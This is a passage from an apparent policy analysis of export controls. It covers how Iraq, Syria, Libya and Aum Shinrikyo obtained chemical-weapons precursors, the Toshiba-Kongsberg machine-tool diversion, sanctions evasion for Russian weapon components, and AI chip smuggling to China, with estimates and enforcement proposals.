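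A stolen reaction vessel equips one factory, but model weights are a file, so a thief can copy them for any number of users, and no one can get every copy back. The Bureau cited this risk as a reason to refuse nearly every application, which is reasonable for licensed transfers. But licensing does not stop someone from breaking into the developer's own computers, so much of the protection would have to come from security requirements that apply at home as well as abroad.

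Computation is also an imperfect measure of danger. Nobody can read a model's abilities from the numbers that make up its weights, and testers may miss an ability that users discover later. Better training methods also reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If that amount halves every year, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations will need only 2.5 × 10^25 two years later and fall well below the threshold. Larger budgets, meanwhile, may push harmless models above it. Regulators cannot both lower the threshold to keep up with better methods and raise it to spare ordinary products.

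A more basic difficulty is that a control on closed weights can delay the spread of an ability only until someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. In January 2025 the Bureau judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because open developers had used less computing power and partly because closed developers had better methods that they kept secret. These advantages may not last, since an open developer can obtain more chips or work out the same methods.

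A government could extend the controls to open weights, but it would then be licensing publication, as the Dutch government did with Fouchier's paper, and it could not stop a developer in a country that chose not to join. Without that extension, a licence for closed weights is most useful when the model is well ahead of any that can be freely downloaded. The licence could then give defenders time to repair the software flaws such a model can find. The American government allowed roughly this when it let selected operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 before other customers.

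## How Iraq, Libya, Syria and Aum Shinrikyo obtained chemicals

Governments have more chances to stop a chemical than a computer file, because a chemical has to be made, stored and shipped. Iraq, Libya, Syria and the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo still obtained chemicals for weapons. Some of their suppliers needed no licence, some broke the rules, and some had written government permission. Aum bought its chemicals in Japan, where no export official would see the order.

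### Iraq and Syria before the lists

Iraq built its chemical weapons industry during its war with Iran, which began in 1980. It later told UN inspectors it had made about 3,850 tonnes of mustard gas and nerve agents. The buyer was often the State Establishment for Pesticide Production, whose orders could look legitimate because real pesticide makers also need phosphorus compounds and corrosion-resistant vessels. The West German firm Karl Kolb and its subsidiary Pilot Plant supplied equipment for the main site, near Samarra. In 1983 a Dutch trading company, KBS, sold Iraq about 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol, the mustard gas precursor, from a Belgian plant owned by Phillips Petroleum.

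Few of these orders needed a licence, because governments began to require licences for such chemicals only in 1984.

Syria was buying in the same market. In July 2014, Foreign Secretary William Hague reported the findings of a search of British government files to Parliament in his *Statement on the Historical Role of UK Companies*.

| Chemical | British exports to Syria | Britain began to control it |
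|---|---|---|
| Dimethyl phosphite | Several hundred tonnes in 1983 and again in 1985 | July 1985 |
| Trimethyl phosphite | Several hundred tonnes in 1986 | June 1986 |
| Hydrogen fluoride | A smaller quantity in 1986, through a third country | June 1986 |

All three chemicals have ordinary uses, such as making plastics and medicines, but can also be used to make sarin. Hague judged that Syria had probably used them to make nerve agents. He also said that knowledge of these sales and concern about Iraq had helped bring about the controls.

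The dates show a weakness of listing chemicals one at a time. Britain controlled dimethyl phosphite in July 1985, and the next large sale in the files was of a related chemical that Britain did not control until eleven months later. The files do not show whether Syria changed its order because of the new rule.

Germany's record is similar. In a 2014 answer to the Bundestag, the German government said the great majority of such deliveries to Syria took place before they required a licence.

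These sales became known because Syria had to name its supplier countries when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. That declaration is confidential, so the public learns about a country's sales only if that country's government decides to search its files and publish the result.

Thiodiglycol kept reaching Iraq after 1984, partly through Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who bought it in the United States and Japan. Dutch courts later found that he had supplied more than 1,100 tonnes. Italian police arrested him in 1989 at the United States' request, but he fled to Baghdad and stayed until the 2003 invasion, when he returned to the Netherlands.

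In December 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of an intent to destroy the Kurds as a group. An appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007, and the Supreme Court reduced it by six months in 2009 because the proceedings had lasted so long.

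The war crimes conviction depended on what van Anraat knew about the use of his chemical, and prosecutors did not have to show that the chemical was on a list. But the conviction came 17 years after his last deliveries, long after Iraq had used mustard gas on Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians.

### Imhausen and the plant at Rabta

West Germany had required licences for certain chemical plant since 1984. Imhausen-Chemie, a company in Lahr, nonetheless organised construction of a chemical weapons factory for the Libyan government at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli. On paper, the project was a pharmaceutical plant in Hong Kong called Pharma 150. The state-owned West German company Salzgitter drew up some of the plans.

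West German officials had reason for suspicion well before they acted. The United States raised Rabta with the West German government in 1988, which at first replied that it had no evidence against German firms. Press reports named Imhausen in early January 1989. In February, the government told parliament that its intelligence service had been reporting signs of German involvement for years. The law already covered much of what Imhausen was doing, but the officials who received the warnings did not check where the goods were going.

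In June 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced the company's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, to five years in prison for export and tax offences. The same year, parliament made it a crime for Germans to help anyone produce chemical weapons, even if they did the work abroad. The government also introduced a catch-all control and in 1992 opened a separate federal office for export licensing.

Brockmann reports that the affair also led other countries to control precursors much more strictly. But a list of precursors would not have stopped a company from selling Libya the plant to process them, and the Australia Group added equipment controls only later.

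### Licences for fluorides

Later sales to Syria went through the licensing system. They involved fluorides, which factories use to treat metal surfaces but which can also be precursors of sarin. Germany exported 111 tonnes of them between 2002 and 2006, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Germany sold Syria chemicals with military potential*. The total included 93 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride and 12 tonnes of ammonium hydrogen fluoride, according to the Associated Press report *Germany Supplied 'Dual-Use' Chemicals To Syria*.

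Two weeks later, the economy ministry released figures showing that German firms had exported 360 tonnes of dual-use chemicals to Syria between 1998 and 2011, Naharnet reports. The last approval came in April 2011, a month before sanctions stopped the shipments.

According to DW, the ministry said officials had examined every risk before granting the permits, including diversion to chemical weapons, and had found no cause for concern. After a further review, it concluded that private industry had used the chemicals for civilian purposes. That may well be right, since metal finishers need fluorides and no public evidence connects these shipments with a sarin attack. But the Australia Group's guidelines do not require anyone to visit a buyer after delivery, so the lack of evidence of diversion is only mildly reassuring.

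Britain licensed much smaller amounts, but the political argument about them lasted longer. It approved five sales of sodium fluoride between 2004 and 2010, totalling more than 4,000 kg, according to The Irish Times' *UK approved several chemical exports to Syria*. In January 2012, ten months after the Syrian uprising began, Britain issued two more licences to export 1,000 kg of sodium fluoride and 1,000 kg of potassium fluoride to one company in Damascus, Awad Ammora Co. & Partners, according to the blog Deception in High Places.

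The UK government's *Statement on exports to Syria* (2013) says that the exporter and the buyer had demonstrated a civilian use for the chemicals, finishing aluminium for showers and window frames. The government revoked both export licences after new EU sanctions took effect on 17 June 2012, and nothing was shipped. It presented this as proof that the system worked.

A group of parliamentary committees that oversees arms exports disagreed. According to *UK government approved supply of lethal chemicals to Syria*, in 2014 it called the two approvals "irresponsible" because the civil war had already started, and the government's claim that there had been no grounds for refusal "grossly inaccurate". Asharq Al-Awsat adds that the committees found the five earlier licences "highly questionable".

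The licensing officers checked whether the company finished aluminium, and they had paperwork showing that it did. The MPs questioned whether anyone should send a sarin precursor to Syria at all, when the country was outside the Convention and its government was fighting for survival and could take whatever it needed from a private factory.

Under the Australia Group's guidelines, officials should consider the country's chemical weapons activities as well as the buyer, so the MPs had the better case. The government's defence also omits the five months in which the exporter could lawfully have shipped the chemicals. Sanctions stopped the sale, and without them the licences would have remained valid.

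Officials cannot always tell what an export is for, even when they examine the order closely. In 2003 a British company asked the authorities about a Syrian order for ventilation fans, which were not on any control list. Catch-all controls are meant to encourage such enquiries. Officials treated this one like a licence application and found too little reason to refuse. Hague told Parliament that Syria appeared to have diverted the fans to a chemical weapons facility.

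### Isopropanol from Belgium

Isopropanol is a common solvent and disinfectant that can also be used to make sarin. Since 2013, EU sanctions on Syria have required a licence to export it there at a purity of 95 per cent or more. Between 2014 and 2016, three Belgian companies, AAE Chemie Trading, Anex Customs and Danmar Logistics, sent 168 tonnes of isopropanol to Syria and Lebanon, along with acetone and other solvents, without the required licences.

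In February 2019 an Antwerp court fined the three companies and gave two managers suspended prison sentences. The companies said that they had not known about the requirement and that customs had cleared the goods each time. Nobody has shown that the isopropanol reached a weapons plant.

In this case the item was clearly listed, and the country was under some of the strictest sanctions the EU had. Enforcement still depended on a small trading company checking the list, or on a customs officer noticing that a familiar solvent needed a licence for this one destination. Shipments went on for more than two years, but the customs declarations left a record that investigators could later use in court.

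### Aum Shinrikyo buys at home

On 20 March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The group had killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994.

Aum made its sarin itself, at a compound near Mount Fuji. It set up companies, including Hasegawa Chemical, which ordered the ingredients from Japanese suppliers like any other business customer. The plant it built at the compound was meant to produce about 70 tonnes of sarin.

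Japan was a founding member of the Australia Group and controlled exports of the relevant precursors, but those controls did not apply to sales between Japanese companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and Japan had signed but not ratified it. Japanese law did not specifically forbid anyone to make or keep sarin.

The police had a better chance of finding the group than any export official did. Neighbours had complained about fumes from the compound in the summer of 1994, and investigators later found traces of sarin by-products in the soil there. After a newspaper reported the traces on 1 January 1995, Aum's leaders destroyed most of their stock in response. Their chemists hurriedly prepared the sarin for the subway attack that March, when they expected a police raid.

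Japan's parliament passed two laws within five weeks of the attack. One implemented the Convention, and the other banned the production and possession of sarin and similar substances. Courts sentenced thirteen Aum members to death, including the leader, Shoko Asahara, and Japan executed them all in July 2018.

The Convention now gives governments some information about domestic trade, but it would be of limited use against a group like Aum Shinrikyo, because a company that only buys and uses a Schedule 3 chemical does not have to declare its site. The supplier has the best chance of noticing such a company, if it questions why a new customer wants so much.

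### What Syria left out of its declaration

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. Attention then focused more on what Syria already had than on what it could buy. Inspectors verified the destruction of everything Syria declared, including 27 production facilities, but Syria kept part of its program hidden, and they did not verify the destruction of that part.

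Inspectors doubted Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme from the beginning. By October 2024, Bashar al-Assad's government had amended the declaration 20 times, each time admitting to something it had left out, according to the Syrian human rights group SNHR. Inspectors had opened 26 formal questions about the programme and closed only seven.

Access improved after Assad's fall that December. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (24 May 2026) says that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. Teams had visited more than 20 locations since March 2025 and thought that Syria might have to declare at least four. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained two warfare agents.

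The largest find came in early May 2026, when inspectors discovered dozens of aerial bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites in Syria's northern coastal and central regions, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. In June, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

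In June, Syria's new government amended the declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, a chemical used in making nerve agents, and empty munitions. In July the OPCW's Executive Council restored the rights Syria had lost in 2021, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), an automatic transcript of a UN Security Council meeting, records that this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014.

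The bombs were unfilled, as Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* points out, so destroying them removed delivery equipment but no poison. The 19 open questions are a bigger concern because they involve potentially large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria never declared or inspectors never verified.

The search is far from over. In early November a team identified what it believes is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). Land mines, damaged buildings and missing records slow the work, and inspectors had to leave the country for several weeks in the spring because of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. The Syrian army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

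Funding may also become a problem. Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The OPCW's own missions to Syria appear to be funded for now, since the American representative told the Security Council in September that a trust fund covers their expected costs for 2026 and 2027. The Syrian government's part of the work has no such assurance, and in the same speech the representative asked other countries to support it directly.

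Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible. His view falls short of the treaty's aim but is probably realistic. Libya also made an incomplete declaration of its chemical weapons, in 2004 under Muammar Gaddafi. After his fall in 2011, the new authorities found shells filled with mustard gas that he had kept back. In both countries, inspectors learned about the hidden stocks only after the government that hid them had lost power.

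The Syrian papers may eventually help export officials too. By October the new government had handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Little has been published about who supplied Syria after the 1980s, and any purchase records among the documents could fill some of that gap. An OPCW official briefed the Australia Group's members on the Syrian work at their June meeting.

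### Did controls slow the programmes down?

The best evidence comes from Iraq, where UN inspectors dismantled the weapons industry after the 1991 Gulf War and the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned its scientists after the 2003 invasion.

The licensing rules of the mid-1980s seem to have slowed Iraq's chemical weapons programme and made it more expensive. Iraq started building its own precursor plants near Fallujah, a large investment for a country at war, and was still not self-sufficient in precursors in 1991. It also bought through traders like van Anraat, who added a margin and shipped by roundabout routes. But the controls did not stop the programme, and Iraq produced much of its poison gas after they began.

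Iraq's nerve agents were of poor quality. Inspectors found that its sarin was often only about half pure and did not keep well, so the army had to fill munitions shortly before using them. Supporters of export controls can cite this as a success, arguing that a programme cut off from good suppliers has to use worse ingredients and equipment.

Aum's experience weakens that argument. The group had money, trained chemists and free access to suppliers in one of the world's most advanced chemical markets, yet its plant never came close to the planned output, and the sarin it used in the subway was only about a third pure. Haste explains part of the low purity, but Aum found production difficult despite its advantages, so Iraq might have made bad sarin even without export controls.

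The Iraq Survey Group judged in its 2004 final report that in 2003 Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. A former Iraqi specialist estimated that nerve agents would have taken up to two years, and only if Iraq could import the phosphorus precursors. The group found no credible sign that Iraq had tried to buy them in bulk. So more than a decade after the Gulf War, the supply of listed chemicals still limited Iraq's ability to make nerve agents, the more dangerous weapon.

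In those years, however, Iraq was under UN sanctions that covered nearly all its trade, rather than ordinary export licensing, and inspectors were in the country for most of the 1990s. The Survey Group concluded that Iraq's whole chemical industry had still not recovered by 2003. This is good evidence that cutting off precursors can hold a country back, but much weaker evidence that a list of a few dozen chemicals, applied by cooperating exporters, would have done the same.

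Libya's case also suggests that export controls limited production. In 2004 it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas and no nerve agent, a small output for such an expensive factory. Tighter controls after Rabta probably made it harder to replace the German suppliers, but the publicity also scared companies away, and the United States had hinted that it might bomb the plant.

Syria is the strongest counterexample. It built up a stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals even though the Australia Group had been coordinating controls since 1985. Most of the sales that Britain and Germany disclosed happened before licensing began, so controls may at least have closed off two of Syria's suppliers. If so, Syria found others or learned to make more itself.

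Counting prevented sales would not show how much the controls kept from weapons programmes, even if the statistics included orders that companies and buyers give up without applying for a licence. A refused buyer may get the same chemical elsewhere. Britain's cancellation of two licences is a rare case in which the quantity is known. It stopped two tonnes of fluorides from going to Damascus, but if the customer really was making window frames, it kept nothing from the weapons programme. The EU's refusal figures have the same problem, since nobody knows how many of the refused buyers wanted the chemicals for weapons.

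### Failures and repairs

| Case | Failed step | Repair made since | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, early 1980s | No list covered the chemicals | National controls from 1984; Australia Group lists | Chemicals that no list names yet |
| Libya, Rabta | Officials did not act on warnings about a false destination | Tougher German criminal law, a catch-all control and a new licensing office; equipment lists | Acting on intelligence before a plant is finished |
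| Syria, fluorides | Officials licensed sales on the strength of the buyer's stated use | EU sanctions from 2011; British licences revoked in 2012 | Checking use after delivery |
| Syria, ventilation fans | Officials reviewed an unlisted item and found too little reason to refuse | None specific to this sale | Recognising a weapons use for ordinary goods |
| Belgium, isopropanol | Exporters did not apply and customs cleared the goods | Convictions in 2019 | Common chemicals that need a licence for only a few destinations |
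| Aum Shinrikyo | No border crossing, and no domestic law against making sarin | Two Japanese laws in April 1995; the Convention in force from 1997 | Domestic buyers with no duty to declare |
| Syria's declaration | The government concealed part of its programme | Amended declaration and first destruction in 2026 | 19 questions unresolved in May 2026 and more than 100 suspected locations |

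## How electronics and machine tools reached barred buyers

Investigators can seldom trace a chemical once a factory has used it up. Machines and electronics last longer, and many carry a maker's name or serial number, so there is better evidence of their diversion, meaning delivery to a user or for a use other than the one declared. The best-documented cases involve eight giant machine tools, large numbers of ordinary electronic parts, and AI chips.

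### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

In 1981 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with KGB connections, bought four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba. Each machine was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a ship's propeller 30 feet across. A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool, and its axes are the independent directions in which it can move the tool or the workpiece. Extra axes help it cut a smooth, complicated curve, and a smoother propeller makes less noise. These machines had nine axes, and the members of CoCom, the Western export control body of the Cold War, had agreed not to sell the Soviet Union machine tools with three or more.

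According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine sold four machines for $17.4 million after telling the Japanese trade ministry that they were a simpler, two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled the machines and told its own government that they were for the less capable model. Both governments approved the exports. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more machines, with five axes each, for $10.7 million and described them as drilling machines.

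The list entry was easy to check, since any engineer who looked at the machines could have counted the axes, but the officials had only the seller's description. The Christian Science Monitor reported that an American law firm later found that the highest level of Toshiba Machine had approved the sale.

The United States first received intelligence about the machines in early or mid-1986, more than two years after the Soviet Union had installed the first two. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's personal account, describes what followed. Japan denied the allegation, and in December it rejected a second, better-documented approach, relying on information from Toshiba. The United States raised the matter at a CoCom meeting in January 1987. Norway began a serious investigation within weeks, but Japan waited until April, when American newspapers were reporting the story, and admitted a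 violation that summer.

How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is still disputed. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. American officials also contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Toshiba had an interest in claiming that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for the job, but Norwegian police also found other suppliers. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Some of these also helped to make submarine propellers, so Toshiba was clearly not the only supplier, though its machines may well have improved the propellers.

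The penalties far exceeded the value of the contracts. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and a court convicted the company and two of its executives. Two senior executives of the parent company resigned. Japan also overhauled its licensing procedures. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. In August 1988 the US Congress passed a trade bill with sanctions against both firms, against the wishes of the Reagan administration, which preferred to work with allies to improve CoCom.

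### Ordinary parts in Russian weapons

Ukrainian authorities regularly find Western chips and other components in the Russian missiles and drones they recover. Many of these parts had never been on a control list. They are ordinary components that factories make by the million for cars, household appliances and telephone networks. They perform well below the limits in a typical Wassenaar entry, so the list leaves them out even though a missile may need them. They also fit Wassenaar's selection criteria poorly, because buyers can get them from many countries and no government could examine every sale.

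After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and their partners restricted these goods by destination. They grouped 50 types of goods into tiers on the Common High Priority list, which uses the customs codes that traders already put on their declarations, so customs officers can apply it without an engineer's help. Like the wartime contraband lists, it covers goods because one enemy needs them rather than because they are dangerous in anyone's hands.

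The KSE Institute in Kyiv, which tracks Russia's imports of these goods, is independent of the governments that run the controls but not neutral about the war. The first edition of its tracker, by Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), appeared in April, and the second, by Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in July. The table combines findings from both editions.

| Tier | Goods | What happened after February 2022 |
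|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Hong Kong became the main source, but supplied much less than the Netherlands had |
| 2 | Wireless, satellite navigation and passive components | Russia paid its suppliers as a whole less than the world price |
| 3.A | Discrete components, navigation equipment, digital cameras | China supplied most; imports from India rose briefly in 2024 |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical and other mechanical parts | Probably little decline; Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand sold more |
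| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing circuit boards | Russia paid well above the world price |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | Imports rose, at high Chinese prices |

Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that the value of Russia's imports of all these goods fell by more than half for an extended period and had not returned to its pre-war level. China's share rose from between 25 and 30 per cent before the war to about 75 per cent. Direct sales from the countries that imposed the controls almost disappeared.

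These figures come from Russia's trading partners, because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022. The United Arab Emirates reports nothing at this level of detail, and governments that fear sanctions have a reason to understate their sales. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts evasion.

Records of individual transactions, which were fairly complete until 2023, show a much stronger recovery. An earlier KSE study, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement*, used these records to estimate that Russia's imports of battlefield goods in 2023 were 10 per cent below their pre-sanctions level. The FREE Network, a group of economic research institutes, puts that year's imports of high-priority goods at $12.5 billion, 2 per cent below the pre-war level.

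China reported selling Russia $1.9 billion of high-priority goods in the first half of 2025, according to OSW, a research centre in Warsaw. If that was three-quarters of Russia's imports of these goods, the total was about $5 billion a year, well under half the FREE Network's figure for 2023. Some of the difference may be a real decline, and some probably comes from unreported trade and slightly different lists of goods. The controls clearly caused a sharp drop in 2022, but Russia made up most of it within about a year. Imports have probably fallen again since then, though perhaps by less than the reported figures show.

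In 2025 Russia paid China about four times as much as China's other customers did, a premium of 300 per cent. But for most of the war it paid all its suppliers together less than 50 per cent above the world price, and this smaller premium seems to have declined recently. The two figures use different benchmarks, so both can be correct. Russia was already paying China extra in 2021, possibly because it ordered better goods or smaller quantities, so the controls do not explain the whole 300 per cent. The results also depend heavily on the method used to combine prices for very different products.

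Much of the trade moved to new routes. In 2023 Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million of tier 3.A goods from India in an average month. By August 2024 the monthly figure had reached $137 million. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that they risked sanctions for handling payments for such goods, and by September the figure had fallen to $7 million. Imports from Malaysia also peaked in August, at $20 million of tier 3.B goods, and then collapsed.

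The timing suggests that pressure on banks can work faster than checks on goods. A bank that loses access to dollars loses far more than it earns from a few electronics traders, so it has a strong reason to refuse them. Bruegel's *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* recommends giving banks a larger role in enforcement. Customs figures alone could not have identified the goods, because even before the war Russia took a nearly negligible share of the Western suppliers' exports. China buys so many of the same parts that nobody can tell from the totals which ones it resells to Russia.

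### AI chips sent to China

AI chips are much easier to single out because only a few companies design them and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. The United States has required a licence to send the more powerful ones to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still shipped them in large numbers.

Alan Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the local prosecutor called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case and said the authorities had stopped about $100 million of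 the shipments.

A much larger case became public in March 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the indictment of three men linked to an American server maker, widely believed to be Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers and pass many of them on to China. One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave his trial date as 2 November. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which denies knowing about the scheme.

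| Case | Value | Number of chips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | At least $160 million, including attempts | 1,776 believed to have reached China | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025 | Roughly 80,000 bought, by an outside estimate | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges; one is a fugitive |
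| Greg Lui | More than $300 million alleged | No total given; one order was for 27 servers | Arrest, 1 October 2026 |

The case against Lui, a Californian computer dealer, shows one reason why prevention is hard. He allegedly told manufacturers that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore. The United States did not require a licence to ship this hardware to either country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). So there was no application that might have led an official to ask about the buyer.

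In the larger case, the manufacturer's compliance staff and the US Department of Commerce both inspected the buyer's warehouse, but prosecutors say the conspirators had filled it with thousands of non-working replicas.

Buyers inside the United States get even less scrutiny, because a domestic sale needs no export licence, just as Aum Shinrikyo needed none for its chemicals in Japan. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), CBS News found in November 2026 that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. This finding does not prove a violation, but it means that an investigator who knows the manufacturer's first customer may still know little about who finally uses the chips.

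### How many chips got through

The best-known estimate of the total comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the AI training computing power China acquired that year, with a plausible range of 1 to 40 per cent. The model extrapolates from press reports of known deals. A search of three Chinese online marketplaces, used as a rough check, found 132 offers of banned chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considers those claims unreliable.

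Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a later estimate that also covers 2025. It puts the total up to the end of that year at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit counts a chip faster than an H100 as more than one. The median is about a third of all China's AI computing power.

Epoch, a research institute, estimated total chip smuggling in two ways and combined the results. One calculation starts with chips that court papers or journalists say left the legal supply chain, and the other with the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells. The reported cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Before any discount for false allegations, the total would be about 375,000 if those cases are four-fifths of all smuggling, or 3 million if they are a tenth. Nobody knows the actual share, and Epoch's central guess of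 a quarter draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The total for known cases is also less solid than it looks, because two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of it. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. Epoch's figure for 2024 is close to CNAS's, but Epoch borrowed part of CNAS's method, so the agreement is only weak confirmation. The evidence shows that smuggling supplied a significant share of China's AI chips, but not whether that share was closer to a tenth or a half.

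### Checking buyers and locating chips

CNAS recommends that chip companies investigate their customers more thoroughly and require their distributors to do the same. It also wants exporters to notify the government whenever a controlled chip leaves the country, crosses another border or changes owner. At present, officials may learn of only the first sale. Rewards for whistleblowers would give employees and rival traders a reason to report what they see.

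Another proposal, location verification, would have chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. The government could make regular proof a condition of an export licence. One method is to time signals between the chip and servers at known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the reply time limits how far the chip can be from each server. Replicas in a warehouse would fail this test. Investigators could also use it to learn which chips had gone missing and who had sold them.

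A location check would do nothing about a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where their owner says they are. When a chip failed to reply to a check, it would also usually be gone already. The checks would mainly help catch repeat offenders early and make distributors more careful about whom they supply.

### Budgets and volumes

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces these controls, had an annual budget of $191 million when CNAS wrote in 2025. About $55 million of that went on enforcement, an amount that had fallen in real terms even though the bureau had taken on the Russian controls and the AI chip rules in 2022. The White House had asked Congress for $313 million for the following year. The servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025 were worth about nine times the annual enforcement budget. CNAS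 calculates that smugglers probably made more than twice that budget in profit from three reported deals.

This comparison overstates the problem somewhat. Investigators do not have to stop every shipment, because one arrest can expose years of earlier ones through bank records and messages. Fines could also cover much of the cost, since CNAS thinks several of the 2024 cases could each have brought penalties of over $200 million. But a smuggler weighs the likely punishment against the profit, and sentences vary. In June 2026 a court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

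More inspectors would not solve everything either. The replica servers were allegedly ready for a government inspection that did take place, and Japanese officials reviewed the Toshiba sale before approving it. In both cases, officials also needed a way to check what the seller told them.

### Large goods, small goods and the price of evasion

Governments generally have a better chance of controlling goods that are rare, large and traceable. Few factories could make a nine-axis propeller mill, so officials had few sellers to watch. A buyer needed specialists to install it, and Kongsberg signed a five-year service agreement. Once the sales became known, investigators could count the machines and name the city they had gone to. None of this is possible with a common chip that costs a few dollars and passes through several wholesalers.

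Size did not stop the Toshiba sale, however, though it made the violation easier to prove afterwards. Machine tools are also the only tier of the high-priority list in which Russia increased its imports. They are as bulky and traceable as anything on the list, but China makes them and is willing to sell. Control therefore seems to depend more on whether the main producers cooperate than on the size of the goods. AI chips are small and easy to ship, but Nvidia dominates the market and is subject to American law, which gives the United States leverage that no country has over bearings or simple processors.

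Defenders of export controls reply that controls can still be useful when some goods get through, because they are partly meant to raise costs and cause delays. CNAS (2023) argued that even if Chinese laboratories could smuggle enough chips for large-scale training, enforcement would force them to spend more to keep up.

This argument is stronger for AI chips than for missile parts. Epoch reports that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Chips are a large part of the cost of training a model, and a developer with a fixed budget who pays double gets half as many. Chips also become outdated quickly, so they are less useful if they arrive late. A missile maker can more easily absorb the extra cost of a cheap component. At Russia's overall premium, a part that costs $10 elsewhere would cost Russia less than $15. Paying four times the usual price for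 Chinese machine tools is a heavier burden, though Russia has kept buying them.

High prices also increase smugglers' profits, so they can attract new suppliers as well as discourage buyers. Supporters of any control that raises costs can claim some success, unless they say in advance how much leakage they would accept. CNAS did this in 2023, when it said that smuggling should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds of chips a year. The low end of its own estimate for 2024 is 10,000 chips.

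## Whether lists can keep up with AI-designed chemicals and proteins

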